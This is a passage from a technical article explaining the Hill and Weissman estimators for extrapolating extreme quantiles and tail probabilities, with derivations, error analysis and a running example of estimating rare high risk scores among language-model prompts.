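# The Weissman estimator: extrapolating extreme quantiles and tail probabilities from Hill estimates

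## Quantiles beyond the data, power-law tails and the Hill estimate

The Weissman estimator, published by Ishay Weissman in 1978, estimates the size of events so rare that the available data probably contain none of them. Hydrologists, insurers and financial risk managers need such estimates when they plan for a flood, claim or loss larger than any on record. The method starts from a high level that can still be estimated from the sample and extrapolates from it along a power law, usually with an exponent from an earlier estimator by Bruce Hill.

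The same problem arises with language models. Suppose a developer samples 5,000 prompts and gives each one a positive risk score, which has no upper limit and is larger when the model comes closer to a harmful answer. A widely used model may receive billions of prompts, so the developer wants to know about scores so high that they occur only once in a billion prompts.

### Events rarer than one in n

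The exceedance probability $p$ of a level is the probability that a new observation is larger than that level. Conversely, the quantile $q(p)$ is the level that a new observation exceeds with probability $p$. For example, one prompt in a hundred scores above $q(0.01)$.

Engineers often quote $1/p$ instead and call it the return period. The standard example, given in the United States Geological Survey (USGS) page *100-Year flood* (2010), is a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year, which has an average recurrence interval of 100 years. A second USGS page, *100 year flood*, translates this average into about 10,000 such floods over a million years, and two of them can fall close together. The chance of at least one in any particular century is about 63 percent. For the developer, a one-in-a-billion score has a return period of a billion prompts.

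The simplest way to estimate an exceedance probability is to count the prompts that score above the level. If 50 of the 5,000 prompts do, the estimate is 1 percent. That count varies from sample to sample, typically by about seven (the square root of 50), or 14 percent. At a level that one prompt in a thousand exceeds, the expected count is only five and the typical error is 45 percent.

When $p < 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, the empirical quantile is the largest observation, as *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework* (2020) notes, so the one-in-a-million score and the one-in-a-billion score get the same estimate. That estimate is almost certainly too low when $np$ is small, because all $n$ observations stay at or below $q(p)$ with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ and tends to 1 as $np$ tends to 0. *A refined Weissman estimator for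 extreme quantiles* (Allouche, El Methni and Girard, 2022) gives this as the reason extrapolation is necessary. With 5,000 prompts and $p = 10^{-9}$, $np$ is 0.000005, and the largest score in the sample is below $q(p)$ with probability 99.9995 percent. The developer would need roughly 690 million prompts to have an even chance of seeing at least one score above $q(p)$.

### Power-law tails

Any estimate beyond the largest observation requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, assumed a form only for the tail and left the rest of the distribution unspecified. The developer therefore needs to know only how the probability falls off among the highest scores, not how ordinary prompts score.

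The simplest such form is the Pareto distribution, for which

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}, \qquad x > \sigma > 0.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the smallest possible value and $\gamma$, the tail index, is a positive number that says how heavy the tail is. With $\gamma = 0.5$, doubling the level divides the exceedance probability by four. With $\gamma = 1$ it only halves it. The useful property is that the starting level makes no difference. For any $u$ above $\sigma$ and any $x > 1$,

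$$\frac{P(X > ux)}{P(X > u)} = x^{-1/\gamma},$$

and $u$ does not appear on the right. The fall in probability between scores of 10 and 20 is the same, in proportion, as the fall between 1,000 and 2,000. Someone who measures it in the first range, where there are data, therefore knows it in the second, where there are none. (The Weissman formula does little more than apply this rule from a high order statistic outward.)

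Real distributions are seldom exactly Pareto, but the theory only requires the ratio above to approach $x^{-1/\gamma}$ as $u$ grows, a property called regular variation. Equivalently, $P(X > x)$ equals $x^{-1/\gamma}$ times a slowly varying factor, such as a constant or a logarithm, that hardly changes when a large $x$ doubles.

The tail of Student's t distribution follows a power law only approximately. Its tail index is $\gamma = 1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom. For $\nu = 2$, the approximation can be checked against the exact formula $P(X > x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - x/\sqrt{x^2+2}\right)$. Under a power law with $\gamma = 0.5$, doubling the level multiplies the exceedance probability by 0.25. The actual factor is 0.434 from 1 to 2, 0.261 from 5 to 10, and 0.253 from 10 to 20, so the power law is badly wrong in the middle of the distribution but nearly right far out. The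 second-order parameter describes how fast a tail approaches a power law, and it governs the bias of the estimates.

Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022) note in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* that a heavy-tailed distribution has finite moments only of order below $1/\gamma$. The variance is infinite when $\gamma$ is 0.5 or more, and the mean is also infinite when $\gamma$ is 1 or more. Averaging the largest raw scores would therefore be a poor way to learn about the tail. Hill's estimator uses their logarithms, which behave much better.

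### The Hill estimate

Sort the observations from largest to smallest, $X_{(1)} \ge X_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge X_{(n)}$. Statisticians call these the order statistics. Choose a number $k$, take the $(k+1)$-th largest as the threshold, and average the logarithms of the $k$ larger observations divided by it:

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}.$$

Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, write it the same way. The threshold estimates the level exceeded with probability $k/n$. With $k = 100$ and 5,000 prompts, that is the score that 2 percent of prompts exceed.

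Suppose the threshold is 10 and the four scores above it are 11, 13, 20 and 50. Their ratios to the threshold are 1.1, 1.3, 2 and 5. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.10, 0.26, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, the Hill estimate, is about 0.67. Multiplying the threshold and every score by 100 leaves the ratios unchanged, so the units do not affect the estimate. Adding 10 to the threshold and every score lowers the estimate to 0.42, although a shift does not change the true tail index. The estimate therefore depends on where a developer sets the zero point of a risk score. Aban and Meerschaert developed a shifted version of the estimator for data that follow a power law only after a constant is subtracted.

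Why average logarithms? Suppose the tail is exactly Pareto above a level $u$, and let $Y = \log(X/u)$ for an observation above $u$. Then

$$P(Y > y) = \frac{P(X > u e^{y})}{P(X > u)} = e^{-y/\gamma},$$

which is an exponential distribution with mean $\gamma$. The tail index is thus the mean of the log excesses, and the obvious estimate of a mean is the sample average. Maximum likelihood leads to the same place: the log-likelihood of $k$ exponential values is $-k\log\gamma - \sum y_i/\gamma$, and it peaks where $\gamma$ equals the average of the $y_i$. The lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* set out Hill's own version of this argument, with a known threshold $u$ and no assumption about the distribution below it.

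The standard error follows in one more step. An exponential variable with mean $\gamma$ has variance $\gamma^2$, so the average of $k$ independent ones has variance $\gamma^2/k$ and a standard error of

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The relative error is 10 percent with $k = 100$ and 5 percent with $k = 400$, whatever the sample size $n$. A developer who uses the top 100 of 5,000 scores knows the slope of the tail about as well as someone with 100 observations from a pure Pareto distribution. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a 95 percent interval based on those 100 scores runs from about 0.4 to 0.6.

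That derivation assumes an exact Pareto tail. Bobbia, Dombry and Varron (2019), in *The coupling method in extreme value theory*, extend it to approximately Pareto tails by bounding the distance between an ideal Pareto sample and the observed exceedances divided by the threshold. The estimate is then approximately normal around $\gamma$, with the same standard error, provided that the departure from a power law beyond the threshold is small compared with $1/\sqrt{k}$. This condition limits how large $k$ can be.

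### Choosing k

The standard error of the Hill estimate, approximately $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$, shrinks as $k$ increases. But increasing $k$ also lowers the threshold, which biases the estimate by including observations from the part of the distribution where the power law does not yet hold.

The t distribution with two degrees of freedom again allows an exact look. If the threshold sits at the level exceeded with probability $s = k/n$, the mean log excess works out at $\log\left(\frac{1-s}{1-2s}\right)/(2s)$, where a pure power law would give 0.5. For 5,000 draws:

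| k | Share of draws above the threshold | Mean log excess (true tail index 0.5) | Bias | Standard error, γ/√k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.502 | 0.002 | 0.158 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.508 | 0.008 | 0.071 |
| 200 | 4% | 0.532 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| 500 | 10% | 0.589 | 0.089 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.719 | 0.219 | 0.016 |

At $k = 10$, almost all of the error is noise. At $k = 1{,}000$, the standard error is small, but the estimate is wrong by more than 40 percent. The combined error is smallest somewhere between $k = 150$ and $k = 200$. An analyst who looked only at the standard error would choose a value from the bottom of the table and confidently report a tail much heavier than the real one.

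Nobody can draw up such a table for real data, since it requires the true distribution. Aban and Meerschaert's practical rule is to take $k$ as large as possible while the largest $k+1$ observations still lie in the part of the tail where the power law holds. The rule is sensible, but it leaves open how to find where that part begins. Drees and colleagues explain that the best $k$ depends on unknown features of the distribution, and that the automatic procedures for estimating it have settings that the user must choose and that affect the result in finite samples.

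People commonly draw a Hill plot, a graph of the estimate against $k$, and look for a flat stretch. Drees and colleagues found that the right-hand side of the plot clearly settles at 1 for 5,000 draws from a Pareto distribution with $\gamma = 1$. For 5,000 draws from a stable distribution (a family with power-law tails that are not exactly Pareto) with $\gamma = 5$, they wrote that "one would have to be paranormal" to read the true value off the graph with confidence. A logarithmic scale for $k$, which gives more room to the small values, helped in the stable case but makes the plot worse for exact Pareto data. Since an analyst never knows which case applies, Drees and colleagues recommend drawing both versions of the plot.

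### Notation and assumptions

Many papers work with the tail exponent $\alpha = 1/\gamma$, and some of them, including *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026), call $\alpha$ the tail index. Overestimating $\alpha$ means underestimating $\gamma$, which makes the tail look lighter than it is. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart also take the $k$-th largest observation as the threshold, so one of their $k$ log ratios is always zero. At $k = 100$ this changes the estimate by about 1 percent. Allouche and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the exceedance probability, and Belzile and colleagues write $\xi$ instead of $\gamma$.

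The standard theory assumes that the observations are positive, independent draws from one fixed distribution with a power-law tail and $\gamma > 0$. Strictly, only the threshold and the observations above it need to be positive, because the estimate uses their logarithms. The independence assumption can be partly relaxed. Drees and colleagues list several kinds of dependent series, including moving averages and some models of financial volatility, for which the Hill estimate still converges to $\gamma$. But the standard error $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$ relies on independence, so *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) urges caution in applying the Weissman estimator to stock-market data. The same concern would apply to a set of 5,000 prompts with many near-duplicates. The assumption of one fixed distribution is harder to relax, because the billion future prompts must come from the same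 source as the 5,000 in the sample.

The Hill estimate cannot be used to check whether the tail is heavy, because it is an average of positive logarithms and so is positive for any data. Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan (1989), in *A Moment Estimator for the Index of an Extreme-Value Distribution*, show that it tends to zero as the sample grows if the true tail is light or has an upper limit, but in a finite sample it is still positive. If the variable has an upper limit, extrapolating far enough along the fitted power law therefore predicts values above that limit. If the tail is light, the extrapolation overestimates extreme quantiles. For example, with 5,000 exponential scores of mean 1 and $k = 100$, the Hill estimate is about 0.21, and the fitted power law puts the one-in-a-billion score at about 134, when the true value is 20.7.

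## The Weissman formulas for quantiles and tail probabilities

With a threshold and a Hill estimate, a developer can use a few lines of algebra to extend the tail beyond the largest score in the sample. The same algebra estimates either the quantile for a given tail probability or the probability of exceeding a given score.

### Deriving the quantile formula

Under a power law, the probability of exceeding $ux$, divided by the probability of exceeding $u$, is about $x^{-1/\gamma}$ when $u$ is high. Let $u$ be $q(k/n)$, and choose $x$ so that $ux$ is the rarer level $q(p)$. The two probabilities are then $p$ and $k/n$, so

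$$\frac{p}{k/n} \approx \left(\frac{q(p)}{q(k/n)}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

Raising both sides to the power $-\gamma$ gives the ratio of the two quantiles:

$$\frac{q(p)}{q(k/n)} \approx \left(\frac{k}{np}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The quantity in brackets is the extrapolation ratio, $d = k/(np)$, the number of times rarer the target event is than exceeding the threshold. (Allouche and colleagues call it the extrapolation factor.) Two unknowns remain, and the sample supplies an estimate of each. The threshold $X_{(k+1)}$ stands in for $q(k/n)$ and the Hill estimate for $\gamma$, which gives the Weissman estimator:

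$$\hat q(p) = X_{(k+1)}\left(\frac{k}{np}\right)^{\hat\gamma}.$$

Most users take the same $k$ for the threshold and the slope, although Allouche and colleagues use a smaller $k$ for the slope to reduce bias. When $p = k/n$, the extrapolation ratio is 1 and the formula returns the threshold. For more common events, the developer can count occurrences in the data instead of extrapolating.

The derivation implicitly makes the strong assumption that the slowly varying factor is constant at all levels above $u$. Regular variation guarantees the power law for a fixed multiple $x$ as $u$ grows, but in practice the sample limits how large $u$ can be, and $x$ may be in the thousands. A slowly varying factor that hardly changes when the level doubles once can change a good deal over twelve doublings.

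### The running example

Suppose the developer has scored 5,000 prompts and takes $k = 100$. The 101st largest score, the threshold, is 10, and the Hill estimate from the 100 scores above it is 0.5. The formula becomes

$$\hat q(p) = 10\left(\frac{0.02}{p}\right)^{0.5}.$$

For a one-in-a-million score, $0.02/p$ is 20,000. Its square root is about 141.4, so the estimate is 1,414. For a one-in-a-billion score, the ratio is 20 million, its square root is about 4,472, and the estimate is about 44,700.

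| Exceedance probability | Extrapolation ratio d | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (the threshold) | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 44.7 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 1,414 |
| 1 in a billion | 20,000,000 | 44,700 |

With a Hill estimate of 0.5, a score exceeded 100 times less often is 10 times higher. The developer can compare the first three rows with the data, since about five of the 5,000 prompts should score above 44.7 and about one above 100. The last two rows are point estimates far outside the sample, and a small error in the slope affects them much more than the rows above.

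### Tail probabilities and return periods

Often the developer starts from the other end. Perhaps a score of 1,000 marks the point at which an answer would do real damage, and the question is how many prompts will reach it. Solving the quantile formula for $p$, with the level $x$ now given, yields

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{k}{n}\left(\frac{x}{X_{(k+1)}}\right)^{-1/\hat\gamma}.$$

The first factor is the share of the sample above the threshold, and the second is the estimated probability that a value above the threshold also exceeds $x$. In the example, 1,000 is 100 times the threshold and $1/\hat\gamma$ is 2, so the second factor is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying it by the first factor, 0.02, gives a probability of 2 in a million. Among a billion prompts, about 2,000 would score above 1,000.

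The return period is the reciprocal,

$$\frac{1}{\hat p(x)} = \frac{n}{k}\left(\frac{x}{X_{(k+1)}}\right)^{1/\hat\gamma},$$

which is 500,000 prompts for a score of 1,000.

### One straight line

Taking logarithms of the quantile formula gives

$$\log \hat q(p) = \log X_{(k+1)} + \hat\gamma\,\log\frac{k}{np}.$$

This equation is a straight line on a graph of the level against the return period $1/p$, with both axes logarithmic. The line passes through the threshold at a return period of $n/k$, and its slope is the Hill estimate. In the example, that point is at a return period of 50 and a score of 10. A return period of a billion is 7.3 factors of ten larger, so with a slope of 0.5 the score rises by 3.65 factors of ten, to about 44,700. The sample covers only the first two of those 7.3 factors, because the largest of 5,000 scores has a return period of about 5,000.

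To find the size of the one-in-a-billion score, the developer starts from a billion on the horizontal axis, goes up to the line and reads off the level. To find the probability of a score above 1,000, the developer starts from 1,000 on the vertical axis, goes across to the line and reads off the position below. The two answers are consistent because they come from the same two fitted numbers. For example, putting the one-in-a-billion level, 44,700, into the probability formula returns one in a billion. But their errors can differ greatly in size. At a slope of 0.5, an error of a factor of 3 in the level corresponds to an error of a factor of 9 in the probability.

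If the $i$-th largest score is plotted at a return period of $n/i$, the Hill estimate is almost exactly the average rise of the top $k$ points from the anchor divided by their average run. The average rise is $\hat\gamma$ by definition, since it is the average amount by which the natural logarithms of the top $k$ scores exceed the logarithm of the threshold. The average run is the mean of $\log(k/i)$, which is 0.97 for $k = 100$ and approaches 1 as $k$ grows. A more obvious way to find the slope is to fit a least-squares line through the points. Aban and Meerschaert (2004), in *Generalized least-squares estimators for the thickness of heavy tails*, improved on that fit by allowing for the means and covariances of the largest observations, and found a connection between the improved fit and Hill's estimator.

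*Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) points out that the slope term dominates the logarithm of the estimate as the extrapolation ratio grows. It also pools quantile estimates from several samples that share the same extreme quantiles by taking their weighted geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, the heights of the lines. If two equally weighted samples give estimates of 20,000 and 80,000 for the one-in-a-billion score, the pooled estimate is 40,000, whereas an arithmetic mean would give 50,000.

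The anchor and the slope can also vary with predictors. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes work on extreme quantile regression that first estimates a moderately high quantile for given values of the predictors, then estimates a tail index for those values, for example with a Hill estimate that gives more weight to nearby observations. The Weissman formula then combines the two to estimate the extreme quantile. A developer could use this to fit separate lines for prompts about chemistry and prompts about cooking, though each line would be based on fewer high scores.

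### The derivations of 1975 and 1978

Hill and Weissman each derived this line by maximum likelihood, from different starting points. *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* presents both derivations in terms of the tail exponent $\alpha = 1/\gamma$.

In Hill's argument, the tail is exactly $P(X > x) = c\,x^{-\alpha}$ above a known level $u$. An observation above $u$ contributes its density, $\alpha c\,x^{-\alpha-1}$, to the likelihood. An observation below $u$ contributes only the probability of falling there, $1 - cu^{-\alpha}$. If $k$ of the $n$ observations lie above $u$, the likelihood is

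$$L(\alpha, c) = \left(1 - cu^{-\alpha}\right)^{n-k}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\alpha c\,X_{(i)}^{-\alpha-1}.$$

It is largest when $1/\hat\alpha$ is the average of $\log(X_{(i)}/u)$ over the $k$ observations above $u$, and $\hat c = (k/n)u^{\hat\alpha}$. Substituting these values into $c\,x^{-\alpha}$ gives $(k/n)(x/u)^{-\hat\alpha}$, the tail-probability formula with threshold $u$.

Weissman's argument begins with the $k$ largest observations and ignores the rest. For large $n$, and after suitable rescaling, these behave like the $k$ highest points of a random scatter in which the expected number of points above $x$ is $c\,x^{-\alpha}$. Their joint limit distribution provides the likelihood:

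$$L(\alpha, c) = \exp\left(-c\,X_{(k)}^{-\alpha}\right)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\alpha c\,X_{(i)}^{-\alpha-1}.$$

The product is the same as Hill's. The exponential factor is the probability that the scatter contains no other points above the $k$-th largest. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $\hat c = kX_{(k)}^{\hat\alpha}$. Substituting this into the likelihood and maximizing over $\alpha$ shows that $1/\hat\alpha$ is the average of $\log(X_{(i)}/X_{(k)})$ over the $k$ largest observations.

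So both slopes are averages of log ratios. They differ only in the anchor, which is a fixed level for Hill and the $k$-th largest observation for Weissman. (The version in common use today takes the $(k+1)$-th largest.)

Weissman's scale constant is $n$ times Hill's $c$, because Hill's describes the probability that one observation exceeds $x$ and Weissman's describes the expected number out of $n$. With an anchor of 10 and a tail exponent of 2, Hill's constant is $0.02 \times 10^2 = 2$ and Weissman's is $100 \times 10^2 = 10{,}000$. Hill's constant gives $2/1{,}000^2$, or 2 in a million, as the probability of a score above 1,000. Weissman's gives 0.01 as the expected number of such scores in a sample of 5,000, which is the same estimate multiplied by the sample size.

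In *上位 r 個の観測値に基づく確率点の推定*, a Japanese article on estimating quantiles from the $r$ largest observations, 高橋 and 渋谷 write that Weissman's 1978 paper was the first to use extreme value theory and a single set of top values to estimate quantiles with very small exceedance probabilities. The case he studied in detail was the Gumbel model, in which the quantile rises by a fixed amount each time the exceedance probability falls by a factor of ten. Logarithms of power-law data follow this model, so applying the Gumbel formula to the logarithms and exponentiating the result gives the power-law formula.

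Later papers differ somewhat on which quantiles the 1978 method was meant to estimate. *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling* (2020) lists it among methods for high quantiles inside the range of the sample. Bobbia and colleagues credit Weissman with the extrapolation to probabilities of order $1/n$ or smaller, and most of the literature now uses the formula this way. With $n = 5{,}000$ prompts, a probability of one in a billion is 200,000 times smaller than $1/n$.

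### Software

The formula is short enough to use in a spreadsheet, and R packages also provide it. Reynkens (2024), in *Weissman estimator of extreme quantiles*, documents the version in the package ReIns. The user supplies the data, the exceedance probability and a tail-index estimate for each possible $k$. These are typically Hill estimates, though the function accepts others. The function returns a quantile estimate for every $k$, and the user chooses among them.

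The ReIns code uses $(k+1)/(n+1)$ where the formula above has $k/n$, because the true exceedance probability of the $(k+1)$-th largest of $n$ observations averages exactly $(k+1)/(n+1)$ over repeated samples. In the running example, this raises the one-in-a-billion score from about 44,720 to 44,940, or half a percent. At $k = 10$ and the same slope, the difference would be about 5 percent, which could confuse someone comparing two programs but is small compared with the other errors at that $k$.

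Trimming the data first can lead to a more serious mistake. The worked example in the ReIns documentation keeps the 500 largest values of a data set and asks for a quantile with $p = 10^{-5}$. The function then sets $n = 500$, so that probability refers only to the trimmed data. If the developer kept only the top 1,000 of the 5,000 scores, a one-in-a-billion prompt would correspond to $p = 5 \times 10^{-9}$ among those 1,000. Entering $10^{-9}$ instead would give an estimate of 100,000, more than twice the intended 44,700.

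Usseglio-Carleve, in *extQuant*, describes a second R function, which uses the Hill estimate by default and offers a bias-reduced option. Unlike ReIns, it selects $k$ automatically unless the user supplies a value. Its probability argument is called `tau`. Some authors use the exceedance probability $p$ and others the quantile level $1-p$, so users should check which one a program takes. Any implementation is worth testing by hand, since Belzile and colleagues found that some extreme-value packages contain incorrect density and distribution functions. A quick test for the Weissman formula is to enter a quantile estimate into the probability function and check that it returns the original $p$.

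### The plot against k

ReIns can also plot the estimated quantile against $k$, with each point using its own threshold and Hill estimate. If the tail follows a power law exactly, the plot should be level apart from noise. In the running example, doubling $k$ to 200 should divide the threshold by $\sqrt 2$, from 10 to about 7.1. The extrapolation ratio doubles, so its square root rises by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ and the estimate stays at 44,700. A steady climb or fall means that the slope changes as the analyst includes lower observations. The plot therefore helps reveal estimates that depend heavily on the choice of $k$.

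Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, found such a climb when they estimated the 100-year return level of daily rainfall in Padova. They used 3,311 totals above 2 millimetres from the summers of 1878 to 2016, and the Weissman estimates rose steadily with $k$. For comparison they fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, which has a separate scale parameter and matches a pure power law above a threshold $u$ only when that scale equals $\gamma u$. Its return levels stayed roughly constant, even though its estimates of the tail index varied considerably. The Weissman estimates drifted even though a 100-year level is not a very extreme target for a record of nearly 140 summers, which should contain one or two such events.

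The Padova data also show why a flat stretch in the Hill plot is weak evidence. The plot looked stable up to about $k = 150$, but the tail index estimate there was much higher than the estimates from the generalized Pareto fits. Danielsson and colleagues' automatic search for a stable region selected $k = 54$ or $k = 20$, depending on the range of $k$ searched.

Part of the trouble is that neighbouring points on the plot share most of their data. The estimate at $k = 120$ uses the same 100 observations above the threshold as the estimate at $k = 100$, plus 20 more. For an exact power law, the correlation between those two Hill estimates is $\sqrt{100/120}$, or 0.91. An estimate that is too high at $k = 100$ will usually still be too high at $k = 120$, so the plot will look flat even though both estimates are wrong. Belzile and Davison make the same objection to stability plots for the generalized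 Pareto distribution, which use overlapping samples and do not guarantee that the model fits. They recommend adding checks of fit that concentrate on the upper tail. For example, the developer could count the scores above 14.1, 44.7 and 100 and compare those counts with the 50, 5 and 1 expected from the fitted line.

Even a good fit covers only the range of the data. If the fitted line is right up to 1,000, a sample of 5,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing no score above 1,000. When it contains none, the scores and the plot against $k$ would be the same even if the tail became steeper beyond 1,000 or stopped altogether, and the developer would still read 44,700 off the line.

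## Theory: how an error in the tail index grows with the extrapolation ratio

Even when the tail follows an exact power law beyond the threshold, the developer must estimate the line's height and slope. An error in the height shifts the whole line by the same amount, but an error in the slope tilts it around the threshold, so the resulting error grows with distance from the threshold. For remote targets like the one-in-a-billion score, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the error in the slope.

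### Threshold noise and slope error

Under an exact power law, $\log q(p) = \log q(k/n) + \gamma \log d$, where $d = k/(np)$ is the extrapolation ratio. Subtracting this from the logarithm of the Weissman estimate gives the error:

$$\log\frac{\hat q(p)}{q(p)} = \log\frac{X_{(k+1)}}{q(k/n)} + (\hat\gamma - \gamma)\log d.$$

The error in the logarithm of the estimated quantile is the error in the log threshold plus the error in the Hill estimate multiplied by $\log d$, so only the second term grows with the extrapolation ratio. For the one-in-a-billion score, $\log d$ is 16.8. Suppose the true tail index is 0.5 and $k = 100$, so the Hill estimate has a standard error of 0.05. An estimate of 0.55, one standard error too high, adds 0.84 to the logarithm of the quantile estimate and makes the estimate 2.3 times too large. A threshold one standard error too high makes it only 5 percent too large.

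To get the variance of the whole error, one needs the variance of each part and the correlation between them. For a Pareto sample, both follow from the gaps between neighbouring order statistics. The gap between $\log X_{(i+1)}$ and $\log X_{(i)}$ is the smallest of $i$ log excesses, each exponential with mean $\gamma$, and so is itself exponential, with mean $\gamma/i$. The scaled gaps

$$E_i = i\,\log\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(i+1)}}$$

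are therefore independent exponential variables, all with mean $\gamma$. (For $i = n$, the smallest possible value $\sigma$ takes the place of $X_{(n+1)}$.) In terms of these gaps,

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} E_i, \qquad \log X_{(k+1)} = \log\sigma + \sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\frac{E_i}{i}.$$

The Hill estimate uses only the first $k$ gaps and the threshold only the remaining ones, so the two are independent. The Hill estimate has variance $\gamma^2/k$. The log threshold has variance $\gamma^2\sum_{i>k} 1/i^2$, which is about $\gamma^2(1/k - 1/n)$, or nearly $\gamma^2/k$ when $k$ is a small share of the sample. Adding the two parts gives

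$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\log\frac{\hat q(p)}{q(p)}\right) \approx \frac{\gamma^2}{k}\left(1 + (\log d)^2\right).$$

For tails that are only approximately Pareto, the same independence and two variances hold in the limit. *Bias-reduced and variance-corrected asymptotic Gaussian inference about extreme expectiles* (Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve, 2023) uses this result to build confidence intervals.

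The threshold and the slope contribute equally to the variance when $\log d = 1$, which in the running example corresponds to a score that one prompt in 136 exceeds. For the one-in-a-billion score, the threshold contributes only about 0.4 percent of the variance, so a developer can improve that estimate mainly by estimating the slope more precisely.

### The error of a tail probability

The probability formula has the slope in the denominator:

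$$\log\hat p(x) = \log\frac{k}{n} - \frac{1}{\hat\gamma}\log\frac{x}{X_{(k+1)}}.$$

If $p$ is the true probability of exceeding $x$, then $\log(x/q(k/n)) = \gamma\log d$. By differentiation, a small error $\delta$ in the Hill estimate changes $\log\hat p$ by about $\delta\log d/\gamma$. A typical $\delta$ is $\gamma/\sqrt k$, so the typical change is $(\log d)/\sqrt k$, and $\gamma$ has dropped out. It drops out of the threshold's contribution in the same way, leaving

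$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\log\frac{\hat p(x)}{p}\right) \approx \frac{1 + (\log d)^2}{k}.$$

The standard error of a log probability is thus $1/\gamma$ times that of the corresponding log quantile, so probabilities are less certain than quantiles whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, as it is for every power-law tail with a finite mean.

For large $d$, the 95 percent range for the probability extends in each direction by about $1.96/\sqrt k$ of the extrapolated distance, measured in orders of magnitude. With $k = 100$, that is about a fifth of the distance. The one-in-a-billion score lies 7.3 orders of magnitude beyond the threshold, so its probability is uncertain by about 1.4 orders of magnitude in each direction.

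### Error factors for the 5,000 prompts

The table gives the factor by which to multiply and divide an estimate to get a 95 percent range, assuming an exact Pareto tail with $\gamma = 0.5$. The threshold is higher with $k = 25$, so the extrapolation ratio is a quarter as large.

| Exceedance probability | k | Extrapolation ratio d | Factor for the quantile | Factor for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
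| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 25 | 25 | 1.94 | 3.75 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 20,000 | 2.65 | 7.04 |
| 1 in a million | 25 | 5,000 | 5.37 | 28.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 | 20,000,000 | 5.21 | 27.1 |
| 1 in a billion | 25 | 5,000,000 | 20.7 | 428 |

With $k = 100$, the estimated one-in-a-billion score is 44,700, with a range from about 8,600 to 233,000. The estimated frequency of scores above 44,700 ranges from one prompt in 27 billion to one in 37 million.

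Going from one in a million to one in a billion makes the event a thousand times rarer but raises the standard error by only about 70 percent, which is why extrapolation over such distances is possible at all. Reducing $k$ from 100 to 25 roughly doubles the standard error, even though the higher threshold shortens the extrapolation. Raising the threshold to make the power law a safer assumption therefore makes the estimate much noisier.

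How many exceedances would be enough? For a 95 percent factor $F$ on the probability, the variance formula requires

$$k = \left(\frac{1.96}{\log F}\right)^2\left(1 + (\log d)^2\right).$$

At $d = 20$ million, estimating to within a factor of ten takes about 205 exceedances, and to within a factor of two about 2,270. If the threshold stays at the top 2 percent of scores, the developer needs about 10,300 prompts for the factor of ten and 113,000 for the factor of two. To get 2,270 exceedances from the existing 5,000 prompts, the developer would have to lower the threshold almost to the median, where few distributions follow a power law.

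To estimate the probability within a factor of two by counting, the developer would need to see about eight scores above the level, which takes about 8 billion prompts. The reduction from 8 billion prompts to 113,000 depends entirely on the assumption that the line stays straight.

### Slopes that are too low and too high

The variance formula for probabilities treats an underestimate and an overestimate of the slope as equally serious. They are not, because $\hat\gamma$ is in the denominator. With the threshold exactly right, the probability formula gives

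$$\frac{\hat p}{p} = d^{\,1-\gamma/\hat\gamma}.$$

For a score that one prompt in a billion truly exceeds, a Hill estimate that is 20 percent too low (0.4 instead of 0.5) gives an exponent of $-0.25$ and a probability estimate about 67 times too small. A Hill estimate that is 20 percent too high gives an exponent of $1/6$ and a probability estimate about 16 times too large. The linear approximation would give a factor of 29 in both cases. The same two errors make the quantile estimate 5.4 times too small or 5.4 times too large, so its error is symmetric on the log scale.

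An error of 20 percent in the estimated tail index is not unusual with 100 exceedances. For an exact Pareto tail, $k\hat\gamma/\gamma$ is a sum of independent exponential variables and follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter $k$. With $k = 100$, 95 percent of estimates lie between 0.814 and 1.205 times the true tail index. Even without error in the threshold, the corresponding estimates of the one-in-a-billion probability range from 47 times too small to 18 times too large, so the larger errors understate the risk.

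### How far one may extrapolate

Smith and Weissman (1987), in *Large deviations of tail estimators based on the Pareto approximation*, studied the relative error of tail probabilities estimated with Hill's estimator. They looked for conditions under which this error tends to zero as both the threshold and the distance beyond it grow, and presented the results as a warning against automatic extrapolation.

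For the Weissman quantile, the standard result is Theorem 4.3.8 in the 2006 monograph by de Haan and Ferreira, which Allouche and colleagues refine. It assumes that the second-order parameter is negative and that the bias of the Hill estimate is at most comparable to its standard error. As $n$ grows, $k$ and $d$ must tend to infinity and $k/n$ to zero. If in addition

$$\frac{\log d}{\sqrt k} \to 0,$$

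then

$$\frac{\sqrt k}{\log d}\left(\frac{\hat q(p)}{q(p)} - 1\right)$$

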